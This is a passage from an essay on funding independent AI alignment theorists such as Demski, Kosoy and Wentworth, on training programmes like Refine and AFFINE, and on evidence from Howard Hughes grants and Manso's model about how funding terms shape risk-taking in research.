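- Salary: $60 an hour × 2,080 hours = $124,800
- Health insurance: $800 a month × 2 people × 12 months = $19,200

He said he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere, so even with full funding he would give up at least $83,200 a year. This loss was certain, unlike the career risk in the earlier examples.

He had applied to two funders in the summer of 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advanced him $10,000, less than four weeks of that budget, and then declined his application. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, had not given him a definite answer by December. Small donors on Patreon were giving about $2,000 a month, a sixth of what he needed. When he announced the Patreon in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of people at the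 top tier to make up a salary. Others urged him to add higher tiers, and someone soon signed up for one at $500.

A single private donor solved Demski's funding problem before he published his request. The two then spent about six months, and some money on lawyers, working out how to transfer the gift sensibly for tax and other purposes. They ended up using Manifund, the platform he had originally written the request for. He expected $100,000 from the donor, or 69% of his budget. Without it, Patreon would have covered two months of the year.

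The money funded a fairly productive 2025. Demski took on four students through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers join an experienced researcher's project, and two of them co-authored his paper for the 2024 ILIAD conference. In that paper, self-modifications were a separate kind of action with known and certain effects. In his paper for the 2025 conference, any action could risk disrupting the agent's own computation, as when a robot moving a box might damage its own processor. Demski considers this an incremental improvement. He was slower to publish recordings of his lectures, because he disliked listening to himself and kept putting off the editing.

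By early 2026 he had funding for that year too and was inviting donations for 2027. MATS did not accept him as a mentor in 2025 but accepted him for the summer of 2026. MATS's *Abram Demski* lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which runs a seminar for newcomers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund turned down Demski's own application in 2024, then included AFFINE in its 2025 recommendations. That may be a coincidence, but an organisation can be easier to fund than a person, if only because the tax position is simpler.

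Demski has also shifted effort from perfecting decision theory to a new model that is closer to what happens at AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when the first should trust the second.

### Kosoy: learning from an incomplete picture

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It starts from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could describe, and no real computer could run it. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists AIXI's flaws as a model of real agents and tries to fix them. For example, a real agent may face traps. If one of two buttons would destroy the agent and nothing indicates which, no method of learning by trial can guarantee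 that it will do nearly as well as an agent that already knew.

Kosoy compares the result she hopes for to cryptography. A proof that a cipher is secure doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but it reduces a vague worry to a list of assumptions that people can check. A proof that an AI design is aligned would have the same limits and value.

Much of Kosoy's recent work concerns the assumption in ordinary learning theory that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. This assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. If Alice and Bob each try to simulate the other exactly, neither simulation finishes. Kosoy therefore uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a car. Physics limits how quickly the car can accelerate, but the learner need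 not assume anything about what the driver will do.

Suppose a courier can take route A, which allows 6 to 10 deliveries a day depending on traffic, or route B, which allows 4 to 20. A courier who knew those ranges but could not predict the traffic could guarantee 6 a day by taking A. In the robust version of this problem, a learner who starts without knowing the ranges has to do nearly as well as that guarantee. The shortfall is its regret:

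regret = T × V* − (expected total reward)

where T is the number of rounds and V* is the best reward anyone could guarantee per round. With 570 deliveries in 100 days, the courier's regret would be 600 − 570, or 30. It doesn't count against the learner that B might have allowed 20 a day, because nobody could have relied on that.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a reasonably fast algorithm for one class of these problems in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. The algorithm estimates which outcomes are possible, chooses the option with the best worst case, and stays with it until the results contradict the estimate. It then widens the estimate and chooses again. They also proved that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, which means that they almost certainly have no fast solution. They describe the work as a small step towards alignment, which seems right because their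 class requires the rules linking choices to outcomes to be linear. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) begins to test Kosoy's framework experimentally, comparing learning agents that use it with standard ones.

Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding more of them to an existing programme helps little. Kosoy disagrees, at least about her own agenda, which she says has many well-defined problems that people could attack in parallel. But in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked donors on Manifund for money to hire a third researcher at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), her group with Alex Appel, and raised nothing.

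CORAL had enough support for its existing work. It had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, with money from the British research agency ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which several people pool their gifts and a random draw decides who directs the total. The money from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund went to Kosoy personally. By October 2026 ARIA and Coefficient Giving were supporting the research, and Vinayak Pathak was publishing under CORAL's name, so Kosoy seems to have found at least one more collaborator after all. The ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project, a separate charitable effort, supports other people who work on the agenda.

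### Wentworth: concepts that different minds share

In his natural abstractions agenda, Wentworth asks why different minds often arrive at the same concepts, and when they must. His standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion, so almost everything an observer knew at the start soon becomes useless. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful. This would be equally true for a human, an alien or a superintelligent machine, because it depends on the gas rather than the observer.

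Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a theorem about translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things, X₁ and X₂, but each explains the connection between them with a concept of their own. Alice wants to know that her concept, Λ, can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

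- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature meets both conditions if X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from either part, and once we know it, the molecules in one part give us no further information about those in the other.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use a complete description of X₁ as his concept, which trivially accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice's concept also depended on a detail found only in X₂, such as the position of one molecule, Bob could not work it out. The same argument with X₂ as Bob's concept shows that X₂ must also be enough to determine Alice's concept. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions are approximately met, which matters because real concepts rarely fit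 them perfectly.

Wentworth hopes to align an AI system by finding human concepts inside it and using them to specify its goal. In *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his annual updates, he sets out a plan to understand abstraction well enough to read a system's concepts reliably, choose a good target among them, and redirect the system's planning towards it.

Temperature is an easy case, however. A commenter on the update objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for humans because of how human minds work, and much less natural for an AI. The theorem gives some reason to take this objection seriously. One can measure a gas's temperature from any large enough part of it, but a person's kindness is hard to judge from a single afternoon, so redundancy would hold only over much longer stretches of their life. Wentworth and Lorell show when translation is guaranteed, but it remains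 open how many of the concepts people care about meet those conditions.

Wentworth calls natural latents, the concepts that meet both conditions, a major foothold, and says his main work is now searching for the next one. One route is to study physical systems directly, for example to explain why technical diagrams take such similar forms in different fields. The other is to look inside neural networks for regularities in how they represent the world. He describes both as very open and says the second is less well understood.

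Wentworth works with David Lorell and has not built an institute. Their paper lists no institution. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report records a $35,000 grant for him to test whether natural abstractions exist in practice. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one didn't score it.

### Freedom, and what it costs

In late 2021, Wentworth made the case for this way of working in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He argued that alignment researchers do not yet know the right way to frame their problems, let alone solve them, so the field needs people who are not committed to the strategies of established researchers and organisations. Someone who joins a group usually adopts its framing. At 29, Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year and chose all his own problems. A grant application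 took him about a day, and a decision usually came in about a month.

That was a good year to apply, since by his account the Long-Term Future Fund was complaining of too few good projects. Three years later Demski, who had a doctorate and seven years of full-time research experience, waited about five months without a definite answer from the same fund. Wentworth had gone about a year between leaving his job and getting his first grant. He thought a better-informed newcomer could get one in a few months, but someone without savings might not be able to wait even that long.

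This freedom can also threaten an agenda's survival. Demski told his donors that he might change his mind about priorities and work on something else, so paying his salary for five years would not guarantee five years of work on tiling. That flexibility is sensible for a researcher and probably good for the research, but an agenda with only one person can end because that person becomes interested in a different problem.

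Independent theorists are isolated partly by where they work. Demski's office took up half of his bedroom when he wrote his request, and one version of his MATS profile had him mentoring from Grand Rapids, far from the field's main centres in Berkeley and London. Video calls and students help with this, but serious criticism is harder to get. Wentworth notes that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining the problems is so much work. Chan, Lang and Jenner did that work for him in *Natural Abstractions*, which gives formal proofs of several of his results and criticises the agenda's progress, its relevance to alignment and his methods. Few lone theorists get such careful criticism, whereas a doctoral student can at least expect examiners to read the thesis.

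Credentials are a further difficulty. In late 2024 Demski had 19 academic-style papers, 12 of them peer-reviewed, with 294 citations between them, and 217 posts on the forum LessWrong. Many alignment researchers have read those posts, but a computer science department would probably give them little weight. Wentworth never went to graduate school, though he could presumably fall back on his experience in data science. Kosoy has reduced this risk more deliberately than the others. She publishes some of her results as ordinary learning theory, which reviewers can judge without having an opinion about alignment, and she and Appel had a paper at one of learning theory's main conferences in 2025.

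Kosoy also has more sources of money, which looks safer than depending on one donor for two-thirds of a budget. If five funders gave equal amounts, losing one would cost CORAL 20% of its funding. But the three theorists have dealt with many of the same funders. The Long-Term Future Fund supported both Kosoy and Wentworth, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Kosoy, rejected Demski and then recommended a grant to AFFINE. MIRI had employed Demski and helped to pay Kosoy. If these few funders all decided that theory was too slow, as MIRI's leaders did, CORAL could lose several sources at once.

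### What AI changes for a lone theorist

AI models now prove major theorems, and this could change what one person can do with a small grant. For example, Kosoy and Pathak spent several months discussing the robust-learning problem with OpenAI's models. Mostly by themselves, they proved the hardness results and developed a first algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the algorithm so that regret grows roughly as √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this cuts regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

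The improvement came largely from checking the results after every round. The first algorithm played an option for a fixed number of rounds before checking whether the outcomes fit its hypothesis, even if they had started to look wrong much earlier. A colleague might well have suggested the change, but very few people work on CORAL. In Kitcher's terms, a capable AI model could lower the critical mass an agenda needs to make progress.

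Demski described a similar experience in 2026, saying that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point for him and that he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new way. AFFINE's organisers found a later model, Claude Fable, much better still at technical mathematics.

They argue that AI improves fastest at research within an established framework, where good answers are easy to check and reward. It is weaker when nobody has worked out how to state the problem, and people find it hard to evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves. They therefore don't conclude that models will soon do the whole job, and they see finding the right question as the scarce skill now. Wentworth largely agrees. He expects human understanding to remain the main bottleneck even if short timelines force researchers to hand some work to AI, because somebody has to tell real progress from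 plausible nonsense.

Suppose a result takes ten years of work, three spent finding the right definitions and seven proving things about them. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster but doesn't help with the definitions, the total falls to 3.7 years. If the definitions take seven years and the proofs three, it falls only to 7.3. Kosoy, who has a list of well-defined problems, therefore stands to gain more from current models than Wentworth does while he is looking for his next foothold. Demski is probably somewhere in between, since he can build on logical induction but is still changing his model of trust.

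The organisers' argument describes models as of mid-2026, and they have a stake in it, since they run a seminar that teaches people to frame problems. Models may get better at framing too. But the robust-learning paper fits their argument, since GPT-6 Astra found the better algorithm after people had chosen the problem, defined regret in an unusual way and collected months of notes. Computer-checked proofs will not remove this dependence on people, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem about trust is valid but not whether its definition of trust is the one people need.

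Faster mathematics also helps with the objection Demski considers most serious. He wrote in his funding request that such abstract work often takes decades to reach practical use, while many people expect superintelligence within a few years. He thought AI might soon speed the work up considerably, though possibly too late. If the theory took five years instead of twenty, more funders might think it worth supporting.

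Capable AI models are less clearly good for theorists' careers. A theorist who uses one can produce more of the intermediate results that outsiders recognise, which should reduce the risk of ending a grant with nothing to show. But everyone else can do the same, and a theorem is weaker evidence of its author's ability when a model may have found the proof. Demski's ability to choose good questions is probably worth more than it used to be, but a hiring committee would find that ability the hardest to see in a list of publications.

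## Junior researchers: the Refine incubator and the AFFINE seminar

It isn't obvious that newcomers can do the work an unfashionable agenda requires, whatever the risk to their careers. In 2022 Conjecture, a London AI safety company, ran a small programme called Refine to help people early in their alignment careers come up with entirely new agendas.

### Refine

Adam Shimi, who designed and ran Refine, wanted more conceptual research, which tries to work out what the alignment problem is and what a solution would have to look like. He argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that the usual routes into the field worked against variety. MATS and AI Safety Camp mostly placed newcomers under established researchers, on established agendas. This trained people quickly, but they absorbed their mentors' assumptions and then found it hard to see the problem any other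 way. People who started alone avoided this but got almost no feedback.

Shimi modelled Refine on startup incubators. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for five people to take part from August to October 2022, and Conjecture hosted them, first in France and then in London. Conjecture offered participants free travel and housing and about $3,000 a month after tax. They were to spend the first two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and what makes alignment hard. For the next ten weeks, they would propose ideas, discuss each idea's assumptions and weaknesses with Shimi, and then either develop the idea or write it up and move on. Five established researchers, including Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to assess at least some of the results.

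Shimi looked above all for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for founders who keep finding ways round obstacles. He ranked access to unusual ideas second and knowledge of alignment last, because he thought such knowledge could narrow what people were willing to consider. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Only one of them was relatively new to alignment; two were already deeply involved in the field and two had thought about it a lot on their own, so Refine did not really test complete beginners.

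In November 2022, Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

Shimi thought he had not tried hard enough to recruit the people he wanted. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. He also thought he should have insisted on people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could bear the emotional and financial strain of independence, had their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the five did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least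 one. He would also have started the programme with more exercises, a search for holes in existing accounts of alignment, and a brief overview of current research.

That last remedy could easily backfire, since a newcomer who begins with a tour of current research may well end up working on the same things. Two of the five had stayed close to established approaches even without the tour. Changing where he recruited seems more promising. A reader of the call for applicants suggested that people who have mastered another field are much better at applying its insights to a new one. This fits Murfet, who came to alignment from algebraic geometry, and ARC's recruitment of physicists. Knowing something that alignment researchers don't may matter more for a fresh view than being new to research.

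By the time he wrote the post-mortem, Shimi also doubted the aim of training people to find new agendas, which he argued leaves the next generation to work out what alignment requires. He thought that might make sense with plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas of their own, but he had a plan for tackling the question himself at Conjecture. He also thought he was worse at running programmes than most people who run them. He planned no more cohorts, partly because MATS and others were making more room for conceptual work, although he did not expect MATS to reach people from very different backgrounds.

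The participants were much happier with Refine than Shimi's score suggests. All five said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and several established researchers told Shimi that participants had left with a deep understanding of the problem. Others were more negative. Shimi also acknowledged that some of the five had already been working on alignment before they arrived.

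### What five people can show

A result of 0 out of 5 rules out very little. If each participant has a chance p of producing a radically different agenda, the chance that all five fail is (1 − p)^5.

| Chance of success for each participant | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 45% | 5% |

A success rate of 10% would have been excellent, given that Arb Research found only about seventy safety agendas in the whole field. But even at that rate, a funder would need 29 participants, or about six cohorts of Refine's size, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

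Shimi also gave his score only a few weeks after the three-month programme ended, whereas MIRI's salaried team took three years to reach logical induction. Refine had no comparison group, so nobody can say what the five participants would have done without it. This makes the participants' praise as hard to interpret as the score.

Some of their later work looks better than 0 out of 5. Leake founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations. Its main agenda was called QACI, and it hoped to make significant progress within months or years on a form of alignment that would work even for superintelligent systems. This is much closer to what Shimi wanted, though he might still not call it radically different, since it belongs to an existing branch of theory.

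Gietelink Oldenziel is the doctoral student whose emails prompted Murfet to look for a use for singular learning theory in alignment. He also helped start ILIAD, a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment. Iliad (2026), the organisation that runs them, planned for 150 to 200 people at the third conference, in August. Linsefors has helped run AI Safety Camp, which supplied Demski's students. Neither needed their own agenda to help unfashionable ones survive. By persuading Murfet, an established mathematician, to change subject, Gietelink Oldenziel may have done more for alignment theory than most new agendas would.

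### A month without output at AFFINE

AFFINE, the network where Demski works, asked much less of newcomers, who did not have to produce any research. From 28 April to 28 May 2026, thirty participants in its seminar lived in a Czech chateau and tried to understand the alignment problem. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) put the cost of preparing and running the seminar at $179,520, or about $6,000 per participant, which a private donor covered. Participants got free food and lodging, but AFFINE was still looking for money to pay stipends when applications opened.

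AFFINE had mentors, but participants learned mostly from each other. They studied a topic until they could teach it, then used an app to tell others they could explain it. The organisers thought that there were too few good mentors for everyone, and that working under one discouraged people from taking responsibility for the whole problem.

The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output. According to AFFINE, participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant, commenting on AFFINE's retrospective, recalled a compulsory session halfway through at which the organisers told everyone to stop, because they were putting far too much effort into producing something to show. The organisers say they eventually had to state the goal, which was ambitious theory rather than anything participants could make significant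 headway on in a month.

Participants had good reasons for their suspicion. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* had said that, if funding allowed, the organisers would pick about ten people for a year-long fellowship, partly on how well they collaborated. AFFINE could promise not to judge anyone's output, but later programmes and employers still would. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* advises newcomers that they need papers and credentials to move from less selective fellowships to more selective ones, and to get jobs.

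Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years on alignment at MIRI, warned on AFFINE's funding page that its planned presentations could create pressure to "publish or perish". He suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a basic question and explained why the obvious answers failed, even if they had no solution. This seems better than telling people to relax, because it gives them something they can do well.

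In a survey, participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it. They gave 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity and 8.1 for its long-term effect on their mental state. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 other people from the seminar. This last figure is probably the most useful, since isolation is a problem for theorists. The long-term scores are closer to predictions, because participants could hardly have observed those effects yet.

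High scores are also common. MATS reports an average of 9.4 from its fellows, though its question may have differed. All five Refine participants would highly recommend the programme, which its own director scored at zero. Participants evidently enjoy spending time with people who share their interests, whether or not it leads to new research. AFFINE's organisers say that the numbers don't matter and that they cannot measure how freely people thought.

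### Whether beginners should do conceptual work

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave very different advice in 2023. He told junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it is turned into code or theorems, and that they would have to do this themselves. He advised them to find the best mentor they could, even outside alignment, and to prefer work with fast feedback. He thought a senior researcher with hands-on experience might be able to concentrate on high-level ideas, but that a beginner who tried would predictably miss the useful work.

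Ngo singled out Christiano's and Kosoy's theoretical agendas as exciting and thought that even partial success could matter a great deal. But such work seemed to him to need exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions, which few newcomers have. In early 2026 he wrote on AFFINE's funding page that theoretical research could still yield a lot of progress, and he later became one of the seminar's mentors.

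Ngo's rule is useful because someone who has to prove a theorem finds out fairly soon if the idea is confused, which may take years to discover through discussion alone. But the rule works best once somebody has found the right definitions, and in agent foundations that has often been the slowest part. AFFINE's organisers argue that a newcomer can produce recognisable results within months only by accepting an existing way of framing the problem too early. Shimi makes much the same argument against apprenticeship.

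Lucius Bushnaq, another alignment researcher, gave some evidence for their side. He said that the MATS graduates he talked to often seemed not to have heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard. This was only his impression, and he also became a mentor at AFFINE, but a training system that rewards quick papers could well have that effect.

Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach people to do alignment research, was sceptical for a different reason. He found that his students avoided the hard questions by turning to an easier problem, or by reading and studying mathematics. Learning linear algebra may be difficult, but the next step is clear. He thought AFFINE's proposal did not show an understanding of the skills people need when there is no obvious next step. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that learning what others have tried shows which lines of thought predictably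 fail. He expected that most participants would not acquire the research skills Mayer had in mind.

The evidence so far weakly favours Ngo on inventing agendas. Refine freed five capable people from apprenticeship, and they did not quickly produce anything radically different. But keeping an unfashionable agenda going is easier than inventing one. Shimi objected that apprentices adopt their mentor's view of the problem, but an agenda with one ageing or easily distracted researcher needs people who will do that. A student of Kosoy's or Demski's would largely be following Ngo's advice to find a good mentor and prove things.

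### Fellowships and the jobs after them

Research fellowships across the field are hard to get into. MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2026 it had roughly 120 places for about 2,200 applicants, or about 5%, according to MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* (2026). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but also that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should graduate in 2026 alone. At a 3% acceptance rate, 2,250 places would imply 75,000 applications, so many people are probably applying to several programmes each, and their chance of getting into at least one is better than the rates suggest.

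Theory programmes have been easier to enter but much smaller. Iliad took 16 of 40 applicants for its April 2026 Intensive, a month of teaching in the mathematics of alignment. When someone asked whether undergraduate calculus and probability and some self-taught mathematics would be enough, an organiser replied that they probably would have been for the April course. Together, the April Intensive and AFFINE had 46 places, equal to about 2% of the year's expected fellows. Theory's true share is higher, because MATS also has a theory track and Iliad ran more courses.

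The number of places for theorists grew quickly during 2026. Bagiński and Roberts announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* that AFFINE had received so many applications that it was adding an online version. Iliad added three fellowship cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks to the one it had already planned for the autumn. The pay was also better than Refine's. Iliad offered its autumn fellows $6,000 a month towards travel and housing, while MATS (2026) offers $6,400 a month for winter 2027 and also provides housing, meals and travel.

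Jobs are a bigger problem than training places. MATS says that about 75% of its fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. These figures cover every subject, and theorists would probably fare worse. ARC and Kosoy's group are very small, and Resolution is not looking for people who need much mentorship. A few dozen newly trained theorists a year could easily outnumber the junior posts open to them.

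### Founding, joining or trying

A newcomer can found an agenda, join an experienced holdout, or try the work for a few months. The earlier formula for career harm gives very different results for each.

| What the newcomer does | Chance of nothing to show | Loss if that happens | Career cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founds an agenda and works on it for three years | 80% | $260,000 | $208,000 |
| Joins a holdout for three years | 50% | $260,000 | $130,000 |
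| Tries the work for three months | 90% | $32,500 | $29,250 |

The figures are again invented, but the differences between them are plausible. A holdout's students may co-author papers, as two of Demski's did, and a student who does not publish may still get a useful reference. Someone who leaves after three months has forgotten little, so the table includes only three months' pay to cover the search for another job.

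Founders also need the most savings. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises having enough to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year. Someone who wants to spend a year on a new idea would need 18 to 24 months of living costs. At Refine's $3,000 a month, ignoring rent, that is $54,000 to $72,000, which would exclude most recent graduates. Wentworth, who recommends independence, worked as a data scientist first.

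Joining a researcher who still pursues an unfashionable agenda takes fewer resources than starting a new agenda, and it does more to sustain the existing one. Even one student who stayed with Demski's work on tiling would keep it from depending on a single person's interests. MATS matches theory fellows with mentors and expects a concrete result by the end, such as a paper or a formal result, while accepting that theory takes longer than experiments. If the mentor loses funding or changes direction, the student may be left with expertise that nobody else wants.

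Trials are cheap enough to offer to many people. If ten newcomers each tried the work for three months and one then joined a holdout for three years, the total career cost would be about $422,500. If all ten joined for three years, it would be $1.3 million. But the saving only matters if three months is long enough to show who should stay. Benson-Tilsen thinks that learning to approach the core problems probably takes several years, with little feedback along the way, and that much of the benefit of a one-month seminar could be lost without longer support. Leake's case also suggests caution, since Shimi's score in November 2022 did not indicate that one of the five would later found an agent foundations institute.

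AFFINE says it has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027, and it still hopes to fund a longer fellowship in which about ten people would continue for another 11 months. The organisers think it very likely that the fellowship will produce no promising research within the year. A minimal version would need only about $60,000 more than the first seminar cost, but the full budget was $1,616,120 including that seminar, which leaves about $144,000 for each of ten fellows. Demski asked for the same amount to work for a year himself. On research output alone, he would almost certainly be the better choice, so the case for the fellowship depends on what its fellows might do in later years, and on somebody paying them to do it.

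## Long grants that tolerate early failure: the Howard Hughes comparison

Funders of AFFINE's fellowship will need patience, which is easier to justify if patient funding changes what researchers attempt. The best-known evidence that it does comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of accomplished American life scientists. One had long-term support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity. The other relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

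### The terms

Howard Hughes funds people rather than projects. According to Nintil, a blog that re-examined the study, candidates submit a CV and about 3,000 words on their research plans, and the institute interviews those who reach the later stages. A term now lasts seven years. The institute renews more than 80% of its investigators, and the median investigator keeps the support for 16 years. Investigators regard the first review as lenient, with reviewers looking more for new and uncertain projects than for achievements. The second review depends much more on results. Anyone who fails a review still gets two years of funding while the support winds down.

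The winding-down period costs little. If the institute turned down one in five investigators at each review and gave them two more years of full funding, it would fund an average of 0.4 extra years per investigator, adding about 6% to the cost of a seven-year term. A funder that turned down half would pay about 14% more.

NIH grants were stricter. They had short review cycles, required scientists to say in advance what they would deliver, and were hard to renew after a failure.

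### What the investigators did differently

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes but were not appointed. They used each scientist's record to estimate how likely the institute was to appoint them, then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled appointees. They also compared how the two groups changed over time. For example, if appointees went from 2 highly cited papers a year to 3, while similar prizewinners went from 2 to 2.2, the estimated effect would be 0.8 papers a year.

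The main estimates, which Nintil quotes, were large:

| Type of paper | Howard Hughes investigators compared with prizewinners |
|---|---|
| All publications | 39% more |
| Papers in the most cited 1% | 96% more |
| Flops, cited less than anything the scientist published before appointment | 35% more |

The rise in both hits and flops is only weak evidence that investigators took more risks. Flops rose by 35% and total output by 39%, which is about what we would expect if the failure rate had stayed the same. The count of flops also leaves out projects that never produced a paper. The evidence on subject matter is more convincing. Judging by the keywords of their papers, investigators worked on newer topics than the prizewinners and changed topics more after appointment. A wider range of journals also cited their work.

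Like the tenure findings, this evidence is about taking up new topics. A holdout might use the same freedom to stay on an old one, but the study did not test that.

### How much weight the study can bear

Howard Hughes's panel looked for investigators who already had a major paper without their mentor's name on it. Before appointment, the investigators averaged 2.28 times as many papers in the most cited 1% as the prizewinners. By the end of their careers, the ratio was 2.65, an increase of only 16%. The career totals appear to include the earlier papers, which would dilute any later change, so they don't refute the 96% estimate, but they do show how much it depends on the statistical weighting. That weighting can correct only for differences in the data, and a panel that interviews people may notice promise that their publication records don't show.

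Nintil also found that the most successful investigator had 144 papers in the top 1%, compared with 38 for the most successful prizewinner, even though there were five times as many prizewinners. It concluded that the effect was perhaps too good to be true, and that Howard Hughes investigators were so much stronger that no adjustment could easily make the two groups comparable.

Howard Hughes investigators also received support worth about $1 million a year, although it partly replaced government grants, and prestige, which may attract citations by itself. The study compares the whole package, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the lenient first review. The contrast with NIH has since narrowed. Azoulay and colleagues described a typical NIH grant as lasting three years, but they pooled grants going back to 1960, and Nintil found that fewer than 10% of standard NIH grants are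 now that short.

All of this concerns elite biologists with laboratories, and Azoulay has said it is unclear how well the model would scale. The study is reasonable evidence that generous, patient support helps excellent scientists explore, but poor evidence of how large the benefit would be, especially for a mathematician who needs little more than a salary.

A later study looked at the government side. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 and compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth. The riskiest were less likely to win renewal on all four of the study's measures:

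- 11.1 percentage points less likely when the work was disruptive
- 9.5 points when its results were extreme, whether good or bad
- 6.9 points when the investigator had moved away from earlier work
- 4.0 points when the work stood out from what others in the field were studying

The last of these is the closest to an unfashionable agenda. It corresponds to a real but modest drop, from roughly 42% to 38%. However, the sample includes only people who had won a first grant, so it misses ideas too unpopular to get one. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found a sharper penalty for new investigators. They accept that some penalty may be justified, since a funder should stop some failing projects. But when NIH did renew risky grants, patents later cited the resulting papers more often, which suggests that NIH was turning down some good work.

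### Why punishing early failure favours the safe method

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, explains with a simple model why funding terms might have this effect. A researcher works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a safe method, whose odds everyone knows, or a new one, whose odds nobody knows. Let p be the safe method's chance of success, m the new method's expected chance at the start, and q its expected chance once it has succeeded. Trying the new method first, and going back to the safe one if it fails, produces more successes on average when

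m > p / (1 + q − p)

Suppose the safe method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it never does. Then p is 0.5, m is 0.4 and q is 1. The new method is worth trying because m is above the threshold of 0.33. It will probably fail, but if it succeeds the first time, it will succeed the second time too.

Suppose each period is a three-year grant that pays the researcher $100,000 a year. The table compares a funder who stops paying after an early failure with one who guarantees both grants and adds a $50,000 prize for success in the second period.

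| | Safe method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes over two full periods | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Expected pay if an early failure ends the funding | $450,000 | $420,000 |
| Expected pay with both grants guaranteed and a late prize | $625,000 | $635,000 |

Under the first funder, the researcher does better with the safe method, even though the new method is worth more to science. Under the second, the researcher does better by trying the new method, because someone who tries it first has a 70% chance of success in the second period, compared with 50% for someone who never tries it.

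Manso's best contract for encouraging new methods does not reward early success by itself, because the safe method is more likely to produce it. A researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, even a researcher who fails twice may earn more than one who succeeds only at first, because early failure is evidence of having tried something difficult.

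A grant's length matters as well as its tolerance of failure. Manso proves that no series of short contracts can encourage exploration as cheaply as the best long one, and sometimes short contracts can't encourage it at all. If a funder rewards success after one year, researchers choose safe projects, but if it rewards failure, they may as well do nothing. This is a serious problem for theorists who live on one-year grants. A long commitment lets the funder wait for better evidence before deciding what to reward.

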